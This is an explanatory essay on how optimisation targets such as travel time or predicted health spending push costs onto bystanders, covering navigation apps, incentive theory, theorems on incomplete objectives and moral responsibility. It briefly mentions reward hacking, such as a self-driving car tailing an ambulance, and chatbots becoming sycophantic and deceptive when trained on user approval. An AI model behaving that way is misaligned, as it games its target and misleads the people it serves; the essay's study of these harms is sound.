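# Taking responsibility for the external costs of an optimisation target

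## What an optimisation target is and how its costs fall on others

An optimisation target, which engineers also call an objective, is the quantity that people build or train a system to raise or lower. An online shop may tune its recommendations to raise spending, a company that runs a chatbot may train it to earn more thumbs-up ratings, and a navigation app picks routes that lower travel time. Organisations often choose a target because it is easy to measure or compute, and such targets usually leave things out. When a target leaves out harm to other people, the organisation benefits from improving the number while those people bear some of the harm. Philosophers, economists, engineers and lawyers have each worked on parts of the problem of who should answer for this harm and how to find and reduce it.

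### A navigation app as an example

*Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (Bellenguez, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) uses a navigation app to teach computer science students. It treats the road map as a network in which junctions are points and the stretches of road between them are links, each with a time that a car needs to cross it. The target is the total travel time, and the software looks for the chain of links from start to destination that makes it smallest. The choice of links is the decision variable, which the software is free to set. One-way streets and closed roads are constraints, limits that a route must respect even when ignoring them would save time. Travel time is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the driver wants. Most drivers want a good journey, and many would accept an extra minute to avoid a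 frightening junction, but the app uses travel time because a phone can record it.

Companies routing cars over the same road network can choose different targets. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, collected several companies' descriptions of their routing services. Bing Maps bases its routes on travel time in current traffic, and Mapbox on the lowest probability of slowdowns. TomTom has three versions, one of which adds a constraint to its target by seeking the "shortest travel time while keeping the routes sensible". They found no description for Google Maps. Routes that different services recommended for the same trips overlapped by about 76% on average, so the companies' choices send cars down different streets. None of the published descriptions mentions the people who live along the route, though TomTom's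 eco version takes fuel into account.

The Los Angeles Times' *California Commute* (2015) described the consequence in Sherman Oaks, a hilly part of Los Angeles. Google Maps and Waze, a traffic app that Google owns, were steering commuters off congested freeways and through residential streets with few stoplights. The following year, WGBH's *the road less traveled not since waze came to los angeles* (2016) reported a queue of thirty cars on one such street, and a woman who had grown up there blamed Waze. Bellenguez and colleagues write that residents can lose quiet, clean air, safety outside schools, and sometimes a clear road to the hospital. Heavy traffic also wears out streets that weren't planned for it, and local authorities and residents pay for the repairs. Bellenguez and colleagues also note that the driver's saving is sometimes negligible.

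How much of this traffic the apps cause is less certain than the complaints suggest. New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) reported the counterargument that cut-through traffic in Los Angeles is older than the apps. It spoke to a driver, Dustin Ma, who had avoided the 405 freeway by back roads for years, though he now uses Waze when his old shortcuts back up. Simulations differ on where the apps send traffic. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) modelled a freeway in Pasadena, California, and found that traffic moved onto the arterial roads beside it as more drivers used apps. Cornacchia and colleagues simulated Florence, Milan and Rome and found that cars converged on highways and major roads. In Milan, the share of carbon dioxide emissions on those roads rose from about 10% when nobody followed the services to 26% when everybody did.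 Both studies found more cars on arterial roads, where people also live. The Italian team could not test Waze. Apps seem to move traffic, but which streets receive it depends on the city and the service.

### What makes a target convenient

Travel time suits the company that chooses it as a target for several reasons, most of which also apply to other popular targets. The first is that the data already exist, because users' phones report their position and speed, which tells the company the state of the roads. Residents send no such data, and *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) points out that Waze has no explicit way to hear from people who are affected by its routes but do not use it.

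Feedback also arrives quickly. A trip usually ends within the hour, and the company can then compare the predicted and actual arrival times and adjust. Damage to a road surface, or a family's decision to stop letting its children cycle to school, takes months or years to show and may never appear in the company's records.

The mathematics is also tractable, meaning that a computer can find the best answer in reasonable time. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes since 1959, relies on the first part of a shortest route being a shortest route itself. If there were a shorter way to the halfway junction, the driver could swap it in and shorten the whole route. The algorithm can therefore extend the shortest routes it has already found and discard the alternatives.

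With live traffic, the fastest route may not begin with the fastest first part, because the time to cross a road depends on when the car enters it. In an example from Bellenguez and colleagues, a road takes, say, ten minutes for a car that enters before minute 2, and one minute for a car that enters at minute 2. A driver who gets there at minute 1 reaches the destination at minute 11, while a driver who takes a slower way and gets there at minute 2 arrives at minute 3. If roads can behave like this, finding the fastest route becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Dijkstra's algorithm works again, after a small change, under the realistic condition that a car that enters a road earlier also leaves it earlier. If *c*(*t*) is the crossing time for a car that enters at time *t*, the condition is that *t*₁ + *c*(*t*₁) < *t*₂ + *c*(*t*₂) whenever *t*₁ < *t*₂.

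Pure travel time fits this method better than a broader target would. Suppose the company added a charge for every residential street on a route. The first half with the lowest total of minutes and charges might then avoid a residential street but reach the halfway junction a little later, just as the road beyond it fills up. The best whole route could then start with a different first half, one with a higher total, which the algorithm would already have discarded. Engineers have ways round this, but they need more computing or give approximate answers.

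Improving the number also tends to raise revenue. Drivers keep an app that gets them home sooner, and more drivers bring better traffic data and a larger audience for the local advertisements that Waze sells. The link is even closer at Uber, the ride-hailing company, where the target and revenue are almost the same. Overdorf and colleagues describe Uber as matching riders and drivers to maximise its profit while minimising drivers' wages.

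### Side effects and externalities

A side effect of pursuing a target is any result that the target doesn't include. Some side effects are beneficial. In simulated heavy traffic in Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut carbon dioxide emissions by 19 to 22% when every driver followed their routes, which would benefit people who have never used them.

A negative externality is a side effect whose cost falls on people other than the organisation that chose the target. Economists have worked with the idea for more than a century, and Arthur Pigou argued in the 1920s for taxing such costs. They usually use the term more narrowly, for a cost to people outside the transaction. For example, a factory's neighbours breathe its smoke, and neither the factory nor its customers pay them for it. By this narrower definition, the residents of Sherman Oaks suffer an externality, but a driver whom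 the app sends up an icy hill does not, because she is a party to the transaction.

Writers on computing systems often count harm to a system's users as an externality. Overdorf and colleagues borrow a definition from economics in which a group's actions have "significant repercussions on agents outside of the group". Whether this covers users depends on who belongs to the group. If the group contains the company and its customers, harm to those customers is not an externality. If it contains only the people who set the target, every user is outside it. The examples that Overdorf and colleagues give, many of them about users, make sense only on this second reading. A transport textbook, *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), instead defines an externality as falling on someone "who had no say in the first person's decision". By that definition, drivers impose externalities on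 one another, since each car on a crowded freeway delays many others by a few seconds.

The choice of definition matters for both consent and compensation. A user chose to install the app and can delete it. A bystander, someone the system affects who neither uses it nor has a contract with its operator, never agreed to anything and can't opt out by deleting the app. A user may also get something back through the product, such as a refund or a faster trip on another day, whereas a bystander will receive money only through a court, a tax or a city council.

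Still, users often agree to less than the narrow definition implies. In 2026 Google Research published an experiment in ten American cities, in which it had altered Google Maps to steer some trips away from congested stretches of road. iCulture's Dutch report *Dit is waarom Google Maps je onlangs een langere route liet rijden* says that fewer than 2% of the observed trips received a changed route, and that average speeds on the congested stretches rose by about 2%. unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026) reports that the diverted drivers lost about 30 seconds on average compared with the fastest route. Drivers could ignore the suggestion, as the researchers stressed, but a driver who takes it for the fastest route has no reason to. Google has not said whether it told the city governments beforehand. The loss to each driver was tiny and other motorists gained by it, but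 some people still bore it for a goal they had not chosen, and the narrow definition would leave it out. It seems better to keep the wide definition of externality and to remember that, of the people it covers, bystanders have the least protection.

### Seven kinds of externality

*POTs* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018), the longer paper behind their argument about fairness, lists seven externalities common in systems built around optimisation.

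1. Disregard for non-users and environments. Their example is the navigation app, whose model covers the trips of its users and leaves out the residents of the streets they cross.
2. Disregard for certain users. The mobile game Pokémon Go placed its creatures and supplies according to maps of real places, and players in rural areas and black neighbourhoods found fewer of the rare ones.
3. Passing the risks of experiment to users and their surroundings. A company that tries a new feature on live customers learns from its failures, and the customers live through them.
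4. Distributional shift, in which a system meets conditions unlike the data behind it. A voice recogniser that has learned only from men's voices fails to recognise women's.
5. Unfair distribution of errors. An algorithm can score well overall by favouring the likeliest answer, so that its mistakes land on a minority; facial recognition systems, for instance, misclassify the faces of black women.
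6. Unintended actions that fulfil the intended outcome, which researchers also call reward hacking. A self-driving car might cut its travel time by recklessly tailing an ambulance.
7. Mass data collection. A navigation company, to take a case, ends up with a record of where its users live and work, which may leak and which gives the company power even if it does not.

An economist who uses the narrow definition would remove Pokémon Go from this list and call it a poor product for some of its customers. The objection has some force, because a disappointed player can stop playing. It is weaker for facial recognition, because the person in front of the camera is often not the customer.

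### Meeting the target and still doing harm

Some of these cases are plain failures. A voice recogniser that cannot understand women misses its own target, and better data would help both the company and the women. The cars in Sherman Oaks are a different kind of case, as the title of Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* (2019) suggests. One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine the system with perfect data and no bugs. A navigation app with perfect traffic data would still find every back street that saves a minute, and the residents would be no better off.

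The Pasadena simulation comes close to this. As more drivers used apps, travel times on the freeway and the arterial roads converged, until at about 17% use the traffic reached an equilibrium in which no driver could find a faster route. The arterial roads then carried a flow that their lights and stop signs handle badly. Even the drivers may lose, because, as *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* notes, when everyone takes their own fastest route, there may be another arrangement in which everybody arrives sooner.

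Overdorf and colleagues argue that AI safety researchers tend to treat harms of this sort as accidents caused by a badly chosen objective or poor data, and to assume that a company with the right tools will fix them. They argue that a company may instead have chosen its target knowing what it left out, and that Waze has little incentive to spare neighbourhoods whose residents do not use the app. They do not show what anyone at Waze knew or intended. But whatever the original choice was, keeping a target for years while knowing about the harm is a decision. Newspapers have reported the problem for more than a decade, and in 2026 Ricardo Olea, a San Francisco traffic engineer cited by unwire.hk, was still warning that navigation software sometimes sends cars into residential streets. Google's engineers can also take the type of road into account, since in their own experiment they favoured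 detours along similar kinds of road.

An organisation that accepts this has three separate jobs. First, it must find the cost by measuring something its ordinary data leave out. Outsiders can do only part of this because they lack information about the software. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* observes that nobody outside the companies knows exactly how their software calculates a route. Second, the organisation must limit the cost by changing or constraining the target. Third, it must take responsibility for the cost by naming a person or body that has to answer for the target's effects and has the power to change the target.

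One of these jobs can be done without the others. According to Communications of the ACM, the city of Berkeley put giant flowerpots in intersections to slow traffic. The slower speeds feed into the apps' data and make those streets less attractive as shortcuts. This limits the harm there, but the city did the work, and it does not make anyone at Google answerable for the next street.

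## Why a convenient target shifts costs onto people it does not count

A company can shift costs onto other people without anyone wishing them harm. This happens when its target leaves out something people value, both draw on the same limited resource, and someone keeps moving that resource to wherever it raises the target. The resource may be road space, an engineering team's time, the attention of someone scrolling a feed, or places in a hospital programme.

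### An example with a hundred hours

Suppose a navigation company has 100 hours of engineering time a week. Its engineers spend *a* hours finding faster routes and *b* hours keeping through traffic away from people's homes, so *a* + *b* = 100. Drivers gain √*a* from the work on routes, and residents gain √*b* from the work on traffic. The square roots represent diminishing returns, since the first hours fix the worst problems and later hours achieve less. True value, which here gives drivers and residents equal weight, is √*a* + √*b*, but the company's target is only √*a*.

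| Hours on routes (*a*) | Hours on residents (*b*) | Target √*a* | Residents' gain √*b* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 6.32 | 7.75 | 14.07 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 75 | 25 | 8.66 | 5.00 | 13.66 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.95 | 1.00 | 10.95 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

A manager whose bonus depends on the target starts at *a* = 40 and moves all the hours to routes. The target rises from 6.3 to 10, while true value falls from 14.1 to 10. Drivers gain about 3.7 and residents lose about 7.7.

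The first ten hours that the manager moves do no overall damage. True value rises slightly until *a* = 50, so anyone who checked at that point would conclude that the target was working. After that, the losses grow with every hour. Moving the last hour adds 0.05 to the target and takes 1.00 from the residents, twenty times as much, but the target does not include their loss.

The harm depends on the two jobs competing for the same budget. If the work for residents had its own budget, the manager could improve the routes without hurting anybody. Some work helps both sides. In simulations of heavy traffic in Milan, faster routes also cut emissions.

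### Paying for one task out of several

Economists have studied the same problem in wages. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a principal, such as an employer, who hires an agent to do several tasks. The agent finds effort burdensome and divides it among the tasks. The principal sees only imperfect measures of the results and pays a fixed sum plus a commission on each measure.

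One example was a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking to drill the basic skills the tests covered. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her students the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

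Call basic skills task 1 and higher-order thinking task 2, and suppose that the school can measure only task 1. If the test scores contain no random error, the model gives the best commission on them as

α = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, respectively, is worth to the school. *C*₁₂ is the amount by which extra effort on one task raises the teacher's cost of further effort on the other, and *C*₂₂ is how fast her cost of further effort on thinking skills rises as she teaches them more. The ratio *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂ is therefore the effort she withdraws from thinking skills for each unit she adds to basic skills. The school should base the commission on the value of the added effort on basic skills minus the value of the effort on thinking skills that it displaces. Random error in the scores pulls the best commission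 closer to zero, because a commission on a noisy measure makes the teacher's income risky.

For example, suppose an extra hour of drilling is worth 1 to the school, an hour of discussion is worth 2, and each extra hour of drilling displaces half an hour of discussion. The best commission is 1 − 2 × ½ = 0, so the school should pay nothing for test scores even though it can measure them perfectly. If the tasks helped each other, *C*₁₂ would be negative and the school should pay more for scores.

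Holmstrom and Milgrom get a starker result for a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not how careful he is. They assume that only his total hours matter to him, that he is willing to work some hours without a bonus, and that the job is worthless if he takes no care. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads him to put all his effort into finishing on time, so a fixed wage is best even if he doesn't mind risk. Real builders are unlikely to switch so completely, but the model helps explain why home renovation contracts rarely include bonuses for finishing on time. Commercial construction contracts often do, and commercial buyers can specify and check quality.

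The model also suggests that a strong incentive is safe when the person rewarded bears the costs that the incentive does not count. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of restaurants that the chain owns typically get no explicit incentive. Holmström and Milgrom's explanation is that a franchisee also bears any fall in the restaurant's long-term value, so a large reward for today's sales doesn't tempt him to run the place down. They claim only that this evidence is consistent with their theory. A navigation company, unlike the franchisee, gains from traffic on a residential street that it does not own. Kara Baskin, reporting on Holmström's lecture for MIT Sloan, wrote that he thought pay for performance better suited to jobs whose success is easy to quantify.

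Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the targets of AI systems with employment contracts, which also leave things out. A fixed wage works because people will do a decent job without a bonus, and workers fill many of the gaps in their contracts by weighing the consequences of doing what the community considers wrong. Software does neither on its own, so AI developers would have to build in something with the same effect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an incomplete target is a fundamental problem, not merely a result of poor engineering. If they are right, a company can expect its target to have omissions even before it knows what they are.

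### Incomplete targets under sustained optimisation

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked what happens when a system goes on pursuing an incomplete target indefinitely. In their model a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, but the target includes only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. They make the following assumptions:

- Resources are limited. A state of the world *s* is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
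- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute. The target is continuous and rises with every attribute that it includes.
- Each attribute has a floor, a lowest possible value.
- The target never changes, and the system keeps improving it towards the highest value that the limits allow.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles in some final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the target. The target would rise, so the process could not have finished. The same reasoning explains why residents lose the last hour in the example of the engineers.

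They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the target, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being extremely hard. The system starts with a chronological or random feed, which serves diversity and well-being well. In their simulation, utility rose at first, then levelled off and declined. It eventually fell below its starting level for every pair of attributes they tried as the target.

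A second theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for losses to be arbitrarily large. For any level of utility *u*, consider the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and have a utility of at least *u*, ignoring the floors. The condition is that this set is compact for every *u*, which means that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, changing the world too much in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or is undesirable. Losses are arbitrarily large if, for any level of utility, any target of the kind described and any attribute it omits, pursuing the target eventually brings utility down to that level or below when the attribute's floor is low enough.

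Diminishing returns are often enough to satisfy the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this under three assumptions. First, utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. Second, raising an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources. Third, the utility gained per unit of resources never rises as an attribute grows, and eventually shrinks to zero.

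### An objection to the conditions

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when a proxy does harm.

He thinks it is too weak because it doesn't show that anybody loses, since the floors may not be low. His example has two goods, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Neither can fall below zero, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and utility is *x* + *y*. The compactness condition holds. A system that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world began with 3 of each good, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it began with 2 of each.

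He also thinks the condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Suppose utility can never fall below −10. Then every feasible state has a utility of at least −10, and the set of these states is not compact, because they can have less and less of everything without end. Yet a proxy can still do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth replaces compactness with two other conditions. Minimal Balance means that in every best feasible state, some omitted attribute is above its floor. Combined with the first theorem, it implies that optimisation misses the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance, which is stronger, means that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. It implies that optimisation eventually leaves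 things worse than they were at the start. The engineers example satisfies Actual Balance, because the company started at a true value of 14.1 and no allocation with *b* = 0 has a true value above 10. The loss in this example is limited, since the hours for residents cannot fall below zero.

So the result holds in a more modest form. Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove, because once optimisation has pushed the omitted attributes to their lowest possible levels, the only question left is whether the outcome is worse than today. But an organisation can ask that question about a real target. If the target is faster trips, it can ask whether people would prefer their streets as they are, or the fastest possible trips with those streets in the worst state they could reach.

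Both versions concern the long run and don't establish how soon the harm arrives. They also assume that the system controls everything that matters. Neth points out that a lack of control might prevent the harm, and a navigation app controls only part of what happens on a street. The theorems are better evidence for the direction of a target's effects than for their size. Neth sees the same pattern in chatbots, which become sycophantic and deceptive when developers train them on users' approval, because users like that behaviour.

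### When the loss falls on someone else

In these models, the person who sets the target is usually harmed by it. A school that pays for test scores gets students who can't think for themselves, so it has a reason to change how it pays. The designer in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model cares about community well-being, and so is worse off when well-being declines.

A company may care only about what is in the target. In the recommendation example with floors at zero, total utility peaks at 20, when each of the four attributes is 5. Maximising revenue and engagement raises each of them to about 7.1 but reduces diversity and well-being to zero, so total utility falls to 14.1. If the company cares only about revenue and engagement, its own score has risen from 10 to 14.1, so it has no reason to stop.

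The first theorem also applies to this company, because the proof depends only on the target and the resource limit, not on who values the omitted attributes. Neth allows the attributes to stand for the well-being of different people, and compares the omitted ones to parties in a negotiation whose concerns nobody represents. A rise in total utility can hide their losses. In his example where beauty and happiness both start at 2, the total rises by 0.25, but if the beauty belonged to one person and the happiness to another, the first would have lost everything. The target does not count that loss, so a bystander in that position depends on someone else to object.

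### Easier problems and the word "optimal"

Designers also leave things out to make a problem easier to solve. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, describe the life cycle of an optimisation as modelling, measurement, computing and application. In modelling, people choose the target, the decisions and the constraints. In measurement, they decide what to record and how. A delivery company may assume, for instance, that its trucks always use the same amount of fuel per mile so that it doesn't have to record speeds and traffic lights. In computing, they solve the problem, often after simplifying it, and in application they act on the answer. They can leave out a cost to outsiders at any of these steps, carelessly or deliberately.

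Measurement can go wrong even when the target omits nothing. Laufer and colleagues describe how investors tried to apply Harry Markowitz's method for choosing the best mix of assets. The results were worse than human decisions, and worse even than splitting the money equally. The method favoured assets with high estimated returns, and those were often the assets whose returns investors had estimated least accurately. An optimiser selects extreme estimates, and some estimates are extreme because they are wrong. Similarly, a route planner will favour streets whose crossing times it underestimates.

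The main simplification in computing is relaxation, which replaces a hard problem with an easier one. Laufer and colleagues define it formally for minimisation problems. Problem *Q* is a relaxation of problem *P* if *Q* allows every choice that *P* allows and, for each of those choices, the quantity to minimise is no larger in *Q* than in *P*. The lowest value in *Q* is therefore never higher than the lowest value in *P*.

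Leaving an external cost out of a target can fit this definition exactly. Suppose problem *P* is to minimise a trip's minutes plus a two-minute penalty for each residential street, and *Q* is to minimise the minutes alone. Both allow the same routes, and dropping the penalty never raises the total. Suppose one route takes 20 minutes and uses three residential streets, and another takes 22 minutes and uses none. The answer to *Q* is the 20-minute route. The answer to *P* is the 22-minute route, because the penalty raises the other route's total to 26.

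Solving *Q* is fine if the engineers then go back to *P*. The solution shows that no route in *P* can cost less than 20, and when they check the 20-minute route in *P*, they find that it costs 26. The gap of 6 means they may have missed something better. Laufer and colleagues object to engineers who skip this check and call the answer optimal without mentioning the relaxation. They make a similar objection to approximation algorithms, which look for a nearly optimal answer to the original problem. A good one comes with a guarantee, for example that the answer costs at most twice the minimum, and users should know what the guarantee is. Many proxies offer no such bound, as when a hospital uses spending on a patient, which puts no limit on how ill that patient can be.

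An optimal decision is not necessarily justified, even if the engineers solved the original problem perfectly. Laufer and colleagues compare two problems that are identical except that one says "minimise" and the other "maximise". The optimal solution to one is the worst possible answer to the other. They add that any decision can be the optimal solution to some problem, if the designer narrows the permitted choices enough and picks a suitable target. A manager who has already decided what to do can therefore construct a problem that has that decision as its optimal solution. Calling a decision optimal conveys little unless the speaker also states the target and the limits on the choices.

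### Feedback loops

Designers often treat linked decisions as separate. Laufer and colleagues describe a transport authority that first decides how many lanes to reserve for cars with several passengers, and then how much to charge in tolls. Each decision changes the traffic that the other depends on, so making the best choice for each separately may give a poor result overall. Designers can make the same mistake over time, when a system's decisions change the data for its next decision.

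PredPol was a commercial program that used historical crime data to recommend where police should patrol. Critics accused it of reinforcing past bias, and later researchers modelled how this could happen. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have recorded 11 incidents in one and 10 in the other. If they patrol only the district with more records and record one new incident there each day, the totals after thirty days are 41 and 10, and collecting more data this way widens the gap. The first district now appears to have about four times as much crime as the second, and its residents face extra stops and searches.

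Feedback can also limit a harm, as in the Pasadena simulation, where drivers eventually could not find a faster route. But that limit depends on the drivers' travel time, and residents may begin to suffer long before traffic reaches it.

### Predicting spending instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a well-known case of a convenient target in medicine. American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs, and because places are limited, they use software to choose the patients. One widely used product scored patients by predicting how much their health care would cost. Spending is a convenient target because every bill is already recorded, and it is a plausible proxy for need because sick people's care usually costs more.

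Spending is a poor measure of medical need where people who are equally ill get unequal care. Two patients may have the same illnesses, but one can easily reach a doctor and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. An accurate prediction of spending ranks the first patient above the second. In the United States, Black patients are more often in the second patient's position.

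The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at an academic hospital, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026). Unusually, they could see the algorithm's inputs, outputs and target. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* reports that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

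Black patients made up only about 12% of the sample, so a company that checked only patient numbers would have found them over-represented in the programme. Checking the software's accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, because it predicted costs equally well for both groups. The problem appeared only when the researchers compared how ill the patients were. The software met its target, and the patients who lost their places were those whose illness had not led to medical bills.

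Doctors would have struggled to notice this because they meet patients one at a time. *Augmentation or erosion* makes the same point about a plainer failure, the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. An evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Better predictions would have helped the sepsis model, but not the Black patients, because the model in their case was predicting spending.

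Changing what the software predicts helped. Obermeyer and colleagues compared spending with more direct measures of medical need, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) credits the change with gains in accuracy and fairness. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) also describes their corrected algorithm as much fairer and more accurate, but notes their caution that they had studied one algorithm at one medical centre and that the findings may not apply elsewhere. The industry's estimate that such tools cover about 200 million Americans a year refers to the whole class of products, and the study does not show that all of them share the fault.

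Later researchers have used the case to develop ways of choosing a better target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tested a method called AEquity on three candidates: total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. AEquity identified the least biased candidate using only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. A sample that small would make it practical for a health system to compare targets before choosing one.

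Illness is itself a proxy, because the programmes are meant for patients who will benefit from extra care. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the 2019 study, its key assumption is that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit the most. But some very ill patients may gain little from a care programme, while some who are less ill may gain a great deal. If so, selecting patients by even a perfect measure of illness would give some places to the wrong people.

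## Who is answerable for harm that nobody intended

A hypothetical company sells software that helps hospitals choose patients for an extra-care programme. An engineer trains the software on the hospitals' bills to predict how much each patient's care will cost. An executive reads in a memo that poor patients cost less than equally ill richer ones. He decides that a better target would delay the launch by six months, and approves the product. Nobody at the company wishes any patient harm, but a year later the software ranks a poor and very ill man just below the cut-off. He doesn't get into the programme and ends up in intensive care with a complication that the programme would probably have prevented.

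### Four senses of responsibility

Calling someone responsible for the man's complication can mean four things. They may have caused it, in that something they did contributed to it. They may be blameworthy, in that they contributed to it by acting wrongly. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, trace this account of blame, as causation plus fault, to the philosopher Joel Feinberg. They may be liable, and so have to compensate him. Or they may have a duty to put the harm right by helping him, finding other patients in his position and changing the software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people often confuse responsibility with liability and so consider only who has to pay.

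| | Caused the harm? | Blameworthy? | Liable to pay? | Duty to put it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes, by training the software on bills | Only if she should have known better | Seldom in practice, since employers usually pay for mistakes at work | Yes, by reporting the problem and helping to fix it |
| Executive | Yes, by approving the product | Yes, unless he had a good enough reason | Sometimes, depending on the country's law | Yes, by changing the target or withdrawing the product |
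| Company | Yes, through its staff | Philosophers disagree | The likeliest to pay | Yes, even after both of them have left |

It makes more sense to ask who contributed to the harm than who could have prevented it by not doing the work. The engineer might deny that she caused anything, since any other engineer would have used the same bills. But the other engineer could have made the same argument, which would imply that nobody caused the harm.

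Philosophers disagree about whether the company can deserve blame, because it has no mind of its own. Philip Pettit argues that a company can, since it has procedures for weighing reasons and acting on them. Sceptics reply that blaming a company is shorthand for blaming people in it. The company has a duty to put things right whichever side is correct. Even if the engineer and the executive have left, it still has the software and its hospital contracts, and nobody else can find the other patients.

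### Foreseen but not intended

The executive can say that he foresaw the harm but didn't intend it. Moral philosophers have long discussed this defence under the name of the doctrine of double effect, which they trace to Thomas Aquinas's account of killing in self-defence. In its usual form, the doctrine permits an act with a harmful effect if it meets four conditions:

1. The act is not wrong in itself.
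2. The person intends only the good effect.
3. The harm is not the means to the good effect.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the harm.

The standard example of the doctrine of double effect is a pilot who bombs a munitions factory, knowing that some people living nearby will die. The doctrine may permit this, but it forbids bombing the same people to frighten their government into surrender.

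Selling software to hospitals is not wrong in itself, and the executive wanted sales and healthier patients. His plan would have worked just as well if the ill man had found good care elsewhere, so the man's exclusion was not a means to what the executive wanted. An insurer that used the same predictions to avoid expensive patients would fail this test, because excluding them would be how it saved money. Uber's matching of riders and drivers, as Overdorf and colleagues describe it, also fails. If the target includes keeping drivers' wages down, their loss is the means to the company's gain.

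The last condition is the hardest for the executive to meet. He can count only what the company and its patients gained from predicting spending instead of illness, which was an earlier launch and the money saved on data. He cannot set the thousand patients the programme helped against the few it missed, because with a better target the programme would still have had a thousand places, and sicker people would have filled them. If the hospitals had no other way to choose whom to enrol, patients might also have died during six months without the software, and the launch could be defensible. Three years later that reason no longer applies, because the company could have replaced the target and has not.

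Michael Walzer, writing about war, thought the traditional conditions were too easy to meet. He argued that a person who foresees harm to bystanders must also try to reduce it, and must accept some sacrifice to do so. A company that knows its target is hurting people and spends nothing on the problem fails Walzer's condition, however good its intentions.

Some philosophers reject the distinction between intended and foreseen harm. Henry Sidgwick held that, for moral purposes, people intend every consequence they foresee as certain or probable. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon argued that intentions matter when we judge a person's character but generally don't settle whether the act was permissible. Ordinary speakers seem to side with Sidgwick when the side effect is bad. In a study published in 2003, Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves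 a profitable programme and says he doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the programme would harm the environment, 82% said he harmed it intentionally, but when it would help the environment, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. These answers may reflect a wish to blame the chairman more than a view about his state of mind, so they don't show that the distinction is mistaken. They do suggest that "we didn't intend it" will persuade few members of the public.

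Even a successful defence would remove only the blame. Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He does nothing wrong, yet he owes the owner for the furniture. Likewise, if the early launch was justified, the company would still owe something to the man whose health it damaged.

### Careless and deliberate omission

The engineer's defence is instead that she didn't know. Laufer and colleagues distinguish careless from deliberate omission with the example of a custom shirt company that chooses its textile supplier by minimising cost and ends up with a factory where working conditions are dangerous. If the people who set up the problem didn't know about the conditions, the omission was careless, but if they knew, Laufer and colleagues call it "deliberate and malicious".

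"Malicious" is too strong a word for most companies. The executive knew about poor patients and went ahead, but he bore them no ill will and would gladly have helped them at no cost. "Reckless" describes him better. The law commonly grades fault as intentional, reckless or negligent, and a reckless person knowingly takes an unjustified risk with other people's interests. The engineer is at most negligent, meaning she failed to notice a risk that a careful engineer would have noticed.

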